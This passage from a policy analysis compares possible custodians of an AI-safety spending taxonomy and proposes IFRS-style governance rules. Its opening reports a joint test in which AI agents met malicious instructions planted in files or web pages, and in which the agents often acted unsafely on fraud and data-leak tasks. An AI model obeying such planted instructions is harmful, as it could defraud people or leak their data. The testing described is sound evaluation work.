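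The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes ran in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were harmful requests, and others were harmless requests that required the agent to read a file or web page containing a malicious instruction. The larger of the two models tested behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller in about 23 percent. Two other models judged the results, and their judgments differed from those of human annotators in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

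In one category of the earlier language exercise, models passed about 99 percent of tasks. Seah and colleagues think the much lower rates for agents probably reflect a real difficulty, but they warn against comparing the figures directly because the models, risks and amount of data had all changed.

The human annotators also disagreed with each other. They weren't sure, for instance, whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some annotators marked every case "pass" or "fail", while others were quicker to choose "not applicable". Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on ambiguous tasks before testing begins. For a taxonomy, that would mean deciding how to classify a set of sample projects before companies file their first figures.

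In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline tests, then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than the settings did. A custodian could check a draft definition in a similar way, by asking several institutes to classify the same projects and then changing one clause to see how many classifications change.

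The exercises are good evidence that the institutes know how to make measurements comparable, including across languages. But the institutes were measuring models, not sorting research projects or staff into categories, so they would still need someone who had worked on official R&D statistics.

The three exercises also show who has the most influence within the network. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role and found that, in each exercise, the leading institutes ran models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guide. The reports don't record Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three. Those two may have preferred other work, and public reports may leave out some of what they did. But if the network drafted a taxonomy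 the same way, two or three institutes would probably write the definitions and the rest would supply examples.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one published by October 2026.

### Why lists of research priorities can't count spending

Staff from the institutes have also helped to classify safety research. The best-known result is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came from a conference Singapore hosted in April 2025. The conference's planning committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI attended. Wan Sie Lee and Vanessa Wilfred, who co-wrote the document, later contributed to the network's test of agents. Chinese researchers therefore had a role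 in this classification, but they have none in the network's own documents.

The Consensus sorts research into three groups:

- **Assessment** covers ways to measure risk, such as audits, tests for dangerous capabilities and forecasts of AI's effects on society.
- **Development** covers ways to build trustworthy systems. Researchers specify what a system should do, design it accordingly and verify the result.
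- **Control** covers monitoring and intervention once a system is in use, including oversight of very capable systems and work to make society more resilient.

No organisation appears to have a standing duty to revise the list. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, names the Consensus among several efforts that have been "largely moving in isolation". She proposes connecting them through the UN's talks on AI and linking the institutes' network with the UN's scientific panel, which all 193 member states established. That could give China and India a way into the discussion, but she was writing about scientific evidence and evaluation, not companies' budgets.

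The UK's institute has a more detailed classification in its Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that began in July 2025 with £15 million. The project invited proposals in fields such as computational complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science, interpretability and AI control. Classifying work by field helps a mathematician find a relevant problem and the funder find a suitable reviewer. It would be awkward for a developer, whose engineers may use ideas from several of these fields in one week.

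A funder can also classify spending more easily than an accountant can. Applicants to the Alignment Project describe a piece of alignment research and attach a budget, so the funder knows what the money is for before spending it. A developer's mixed training run comes with no such proposal, and the name of a research field does not show an accountant how to divide the run's cost.

The Singapore Consensus has the same double-counting problem as the OECD's tick-boxes. For example, engineers might build a tool that reads a model's internal signals. Using it to look for deception before release is assessment, and using it to raise an alarm after release is control, so the engineers' salaries would fit under both headings.

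Like the Frascati Manual, priority lists can leave out routine safety work, such as investigating abuse reports with established methods. A custodian could borrow category names and explanations from either list, but would have to add routine safety work, rules for dividing shared costs, and a definition of the total budget.

### Independence from developers and from Washington

Governments fund the institutes, whose technical staff can question a company's account of its own research. But some of that expertise comes from the companies. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK's institute. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of its Alignment Project, so the institute has a financial relationship with two companies whose safety spending it might have to classify.

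Developers also have leverage because they control access to unreleased models. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let the UK's institute test the model before launch. Anthropic hasn't explained the decision, and there is no evidence that it was punishing the institute. Still, the institute has the same reason as CAISI not to antagonise developers.

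The US government can restrict access too. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed that request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cited the Telegraph. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said one had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Maintaining a taxonomy does not require access to a model's weights, but the British institute might hesitate to overrule the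 United States on a definition if that could jeopardize its access to American models.

The members also have different jobs. The AI Office enforces a law, while CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would advocate for US interests. NIST also noted that the network's consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, such as its draft guidance on benchmarks.

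Despite these differences, members have agreed on how to run a test, because a regulator and a voluntary testing centre both need reliable scores. The differences would make it harder to agree on which work counts as safety. For example, a team might reduce racial bias in a model used to screen job applicants. The EU's AI Act exists partly to protect people's rights, so the AI Office would have good reason to include the team's work. The US government has told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk guidance, so CAISI would probably object. Members could list the work on a separate line and each decide whether to add it to the total, but the network would then have no single figure for the safety share of a developer that did much of this work.

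## Comparing the candidates and dividing the work among them

None of the candidates could do the whole job well. The bodies that know most about frontier AI have a weak claim to decide for everyone else, while those with wider membership tend to work slowly or have too few safety researchers. Whoever chooses a custodian must therefore either accept a serious weakness or divide the work among several bodies.

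### Rating the candidates

The table below condenses the checklist into eight criteria. The ratings run from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and are judgements made for this reference, so another reader could reasonably change many of them by a point. "Independence" means having no stake in how a ruling turns out. The table omits the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI because it has published no rules, and its rating on every criterion would be "unknown".

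| Criterion | Frontier Model Forum | OECD | SC 42 | NIST and CAISI | EU AI Office | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1: six American companies | 3: member governments, but not China | 5: 49 countries, including China | 2: US officials alone decide | 2: EU states advise; the US and China have no say | 2: no published voting rule, no China |
| Open procedure | 2: one known public consultation | 3: sought outside comments on HAIP, but companies filled most of its task force | 2: paid drafts, officers' employers not listed | 4: public drafts, but no consortium records | 4: independent chairs, but separate workshops for developers | 2: publishes results, but no procedure |
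| Knowledge of safety research | 5: members' own specialists | 2: mostly statisticians and officials | 2: plan omits AI control and dangerous capabilities | 4: respected but small testing team | 3: over 40 safety staff, trouble hiring | 5: several institutes test frontier models |
| Skill at classification | 3: several taxonomies, no known revision | 5: Frascati Manual since 1963 | 3: vocabulary describes systems, not work | 4: revised its taxonomy of attacks | 3: defined general-purpose models | 3: made test scores comparable |
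| Independence | 1: lives on member fees | 4: government money, but needs companies to file | 3: no developer fees, but employers pay drafters | 3: public money, but needs access to models | 3: public money, but investigates the same companies | 3: public money, but needs access to models |
| Speed | 4: 23 documents in under three years | 2: over eight years between manuals | 1: almost three years for one amendment | 3: over four years for a taxonomy, then 15 months to revise it | 4: Code of Practice in under ten months | 4: consensus on evaluations in about two months |
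| Confidential information | 3: members share threats, not budgets | 2: HAIP reports leave it out | 1: does not examine companies' projects | 4: tests unreleased models | 4: can demand it, but perhaps not budgets | 2: only a member could sign an agreement |
| Survival | 2: small budget from six companies | 5: manual in use for decades | 5: no single government or funder controls it | 1: White House has changed its leaders, tasks and terms | 4: rests on an EU law | 1: no apparent legal form or staff |

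Two weightings show how much the choice depends on what a reader values. Each triples the weight of three of the eight criteria, for a maximum score of 70. The first favours knowledge of safety research, skill at classification and speed, and the second favours votes, procedure and independence.

The Forum's eight ratings, for example, add up to 21. Its ratings for expertise and speed add up to 12, so tripling them raises the total to 21 + 24 = 45. Its ratings for votes, procedure and independence add up to only 4, so tripling those instead raises the total to 21 + 8 = 29.

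| Body | Score favouring expertise and speed | Score favouring independence and legitimacy | Ratings of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 47 | 45 | None |
| NIST and CAISI | 47 | 43 | Survival |
| Institutes' network | 46 | 36 | Survival |
| Frontier Model Forum | 45 | 29 | Votes, independence |
| OECD | 44 | 46 | None |
| SC 42 | 34 | 42 | Speed, confidential information |

If expertise and speed count most, the top five candidates are too close to separate. Changing a candidate's rating on either criterion by one point moves its score by three, which is the gap between first and fifth place. If independence and legitimacy count most, the Forum drops from fourth to last and the OECD rises from fifth to first. The AI Office is first or second under both weightings, and NIST stays in the top three.

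If a single rating of 1 disqualifies a body, only the OECD and the AI Office remain. That result depends on a few close judgments. A reader who thinks the United States and China should have a say in any body that classifies their companies might lower the AI Office's rating for votes to 1, which would leave only the OECD. A reader who trusts NIST's older laboratories to withstand political pressure might raise NIST's rating for survival to 2, which would bring it back.

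A total score can hide a disqualifying weakness because high marks on one criterion can offset low marks on another. The Forum comes within two points of the lead in the first column, but however much its members know, nobody outside the membership has a vote. The institutes may have excellent testers, but their network has no legal form and so cannot sign a confidentiality agreement. It is safer to set a minimum for each criterion and add up scores only for the bodies that meet every minimum.

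The two remaining candidates, the OECD and the AI Office, also have weaknesses. The OECD is slow and has few people who understand safety research, and the AI Office would classify companies that it also investigates. Dividing the tasks could make up for the OECD's weaknesses, since other bodies have the people it lacks, but it would help the AI Office less, because its conflict of interest comes from its legal duties.

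### One disputed test under three arrangements

Suppose a developer spends $30 million testing how well a new model finds flaws in other companies' software. The tests show what harm an attacker could do with the model, and the sales team uses the same results to win security firms as customers. The developer wants to count all $30 million as safety spending, and a rival objects. Nobody has tried any of the arrangements below for a safety taxonomy, so the durations given for them are rough estimates.

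| | One body does everything | OECD approves, institutes draft, companies pilot | Industry drafts, a public supervisor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission officials, if the AI Office is custodian | A panel of institute staff and statisticians, unless several governments object | A committee run by companies, then the supervisor |
| Who can appeal | The developer, to the Commission and perhaps a court | Any company or outsider, to the OECD | Any company or outsider, to the supervisor |
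| Time to a final ruling | 2 to 4 months | 6 to 8 months, with an interim ruling after 6 weeks | 4 to 8 months |

If the AI Office did everything, its officials would ask for the test plans, decide how much of the $30 million to count, and publish the ruling. This would be quick and would keep all the records in one office. But the conflict between enforcing the AI Act and classifying spending would remain. The rival could complain, but it might have no legal right to challenge a ruling about somebody else's spending. A court might also refuse to hear the developer's appeal if the taxonomy were voluntary and the ruling had no legal effect.

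Under the OECD, staff from several institutes would draft the categories with people who have worked on R&D statistics. Developers would then apply the draft to the previous year's projects and report where two of their own accountants disagreed. The OECD's members would approve the main categories and appoint a small panel to rule on disputes.

The panel would ask the developer for its test plans from before the dispute, to see which tests it would have run without customers in mind. It would give the developer an interim answer in time for the annual report, then publish an anonymised draft for comment.

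The OECD would have to depart here from its usual practice of deciding by mutual agreement, because one government's objection could hold up a ruling against a company at home. The IFRS Foundation, a non-profit that sets international accounting standards, has a useful model. Its Interpretations Committee answers questions about how existing standards apply to a particular set of facts, normally after 60 days of public comment. Under the Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), the accounting board can stop an answer only if at least four members object. OECD governments could likewise agree that an objection needs support from several members.

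This arrangement has more steps than the others, and each body could blame another for a bad ruling. The institutes would still need developers' cooperation to test models, so the panel should include people who do no testing. China would have no vote at the OECD, but Chinese developers could join the pilot and comment on drafts.

An industry body could draft a rule for the disputed test within a month or two, because its members run such tests. A public supervisor would then invite comments and approve, reject or amend the rule, roughly as the SEC does with FINRA's rules.

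In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that an industry body can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

No such supervisor exists for AI companies in the United States. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. The companies had not settled who could join their authority or how it would share testing with CAISI. The companies could rule on the $30 million within weeks, but the rival that objected could appeal only to those same companies.

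Joint drafting might also need legal protection. Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). An American supervisor would also have little power over Chinese developers. TechCentral made the same criticism of Hassabis's plan, which did not explain how a US-backed body would compel them to take part.

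The OECD-led arrangement does the most of the three to fix the weaknesses in the ratings. It is also the hardest to start, because governments would have to give the OECD a new mandate and several institutes would have to lend it staff.

### Rules a custodian would need

Whichever body takes the job, written rules would limit the damage a self-interested company or government could do. The IFRS Foundation is a good source for such rules because companies also have a lot to gain from the wording of accounting standards. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) notes that the European Union and Japan are among the major economies that use the foundation's standards.

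The IFRS Foundation's *Constitution* (2021) separates funding from technical decisions. The Foundation's 22 trustees arrange the funding and appoint the accounting board, but they must stay out of technical matters. Nobody can be a trustee and a board member at once. A Monitoring Board of public authorities, including the European Commission and the SEC, approves the trustees. A taxonomy would need a much smaller version of this structure, with perhaps five trustees and a board of nine or ten.

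**Limits on funders.** A custodian could take no more than 10 percent of its income from any one company, and no more than a third from all the companies it classifies. These suggested limits would rule out a body like the Forum, which depends on its members' fees. The rest of the money would have to come from governments, foundations and users of the taxonomy's figures, and raising it may be difficult. The IFRS Foundation (2025) reported that just over a quarter of the jurisdictions that require its accounting standards help pay for the board that writes them. The foundation's income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025. IFEA (2025), the foundation behind international audit and ethics standards, is also looking for "more stable and diverse" funding. The EU gives the IFRS Foundation an annual grant, and a taxonomy's custodian would probably need similar public support.

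Funding rules cannot prevent every kind of pressure. In 2025 the SEC warned that it might stop accepting foreign companies' IFRS accounts because of the IFRS Foundation's support for its sustainability board, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*. A government could likewise threaten to stop using a safety taxonomy because it disliked one category.

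**Balanced voting.** The accounting board normally has 14 members, with four each from Asia-Oceania, Europe and the Americas, one from Africa and one from any region. Nine must vote for a new standard, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Six members can therefore block a standard, so the Foundation lets no more than five meet privately to discuss technical matters. A taxonomy board with the same voting rules could give people from AI companies at most five of its 14 seats, so that they could neither pass a definition alone nor block one that everyone else supported.

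The limit on company seats has to change with the size of the board. The IFRS Foundation (2026) has proposed shrinking its boards to between eight and 12 members, partly to save money, and requiring a simple majority plus one. Under that rule, a ten-member board would need seven votes to approve a text, so four members could block it. Companies should therefore hold no more than three seats on a board of that size.

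**Published comments and dissents.** The Foundation posts the comment letters it receives, withholding only passages that would cause harm, such as commercially sensitive details, and the board publishes its replies. Board members who vote against a standard must explain why, and their reasons appear with the final text. A taxonomy's custodian could do the same and still withhold a developer's name and budget when it ruled on a project.

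Open comment periods tend to favour people with something to lose. The IFRS Foundation received 53 letters when it updated its procedures in 2020, and 39 for the later update whose comment period closed in March 2025. It thought the earlier changes had probably attracted more responses from industry bodies and the companies that prepare accounts. Its boards seek out investors separately because investors write fewer letters. A custodian should also seek out investors, legislators and independent researchers, and judge comments by their evidence instead of counting them.

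**Declared interests.** Full-time members of the accounting board must leave their previous employers and cannot keep a right to return. A taxonomy board might struggle to recruit safety researchers on those terms, so it could allow part-time members who publish their employers, shareholdings and grants and withdraw from rulings that affect them. Roles could also overlap at the planned industry authority. 李 reports that its possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, whom the article describes as both a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to CAISI. The companies had not yet contacted some of the people under discussion. Holding two roles does not prove bias, but readers of a ruling should know about both.

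The taxonomy could have a full revision every two years, with interim rulings that expire unless its board confirms them. The Foundation normally reviews a major new standard within five years of its taking effect, and a board that wants to wait longer must explain why and say when it expects to start. Five years is too long for AI, but the duty to explain a delay is worth copying. Careful revision also takes time. The Foundation published changes to its own procedures for comment in December 2024 and approved them in March 2026, even though it did not consider them fundamental.

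Each new version should come with a table that links old categories to new ones, and companies should report at least one year under both versions. Suppose a developer's safety share was 6 percent in 2027 under version 1. In 2028 it is 8 percent under version 1 and 11 percent under version 2. Of the five-point rise from 6 to 11 percent, two points come from a change in the company's spending and three come from the new wording. A reader who saw only the 6 and 11 percent figures would credit the company with more than twice the real increase.

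The custodian would also need a stronger appeals process than the Foundation's. Anyone can complain that the accounting board broke its procedures, and the Foundation publishes the complaint and its reply. But the oversight committee does not reconsider technical decisions, and a breach of procedure does not cancel a standard the board has already issued. A ruling on AI safety spending could change one company's reported figure by tens of millions of dollars, so an appeal panel should be able to send a ruling back for reconsideration when the custodian has ignored important evidence.

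### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A category that grows after companies lobby the board deserves a close look. In the example of the $30 million test, the board might first count only the tests designed to find dangers, then count the whole programme after three developers object. One such change may be sound, for instance if the two kinds of test use the same staff and equipment, but repeated changes over successive revisions would suggest that the companies had captured the board.

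Restated figures also make it easy to spot when safety shares rise only because the taxonomy has become more generous. In that case, most developers' shares go up at each revision but stay flat under the old version. One such rise may correct a real omission, such as routine incident response, but several would need a good explanation.

Rival versions of the taxonomy can spread unnoticed. A company may keep using an old edition because it gives a higher safety share, or a government may issue a national version without the categories it dislikes. The IFRS Foundation permits only one translation of its standards in each language to prevent variants. A custodian could go further and require every published safety share to carry the version number, since two companies' figures for the same year are not comparable if they use different versions.

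A missed review can be the earliest warning, because it appears before any errors in the figures. The custodian may only have lost staff or be waiting for a difficult vote. But if interim rulings pile up unconfirmed and nobody gives a new review date, companies will start settling boundary cases themselves.
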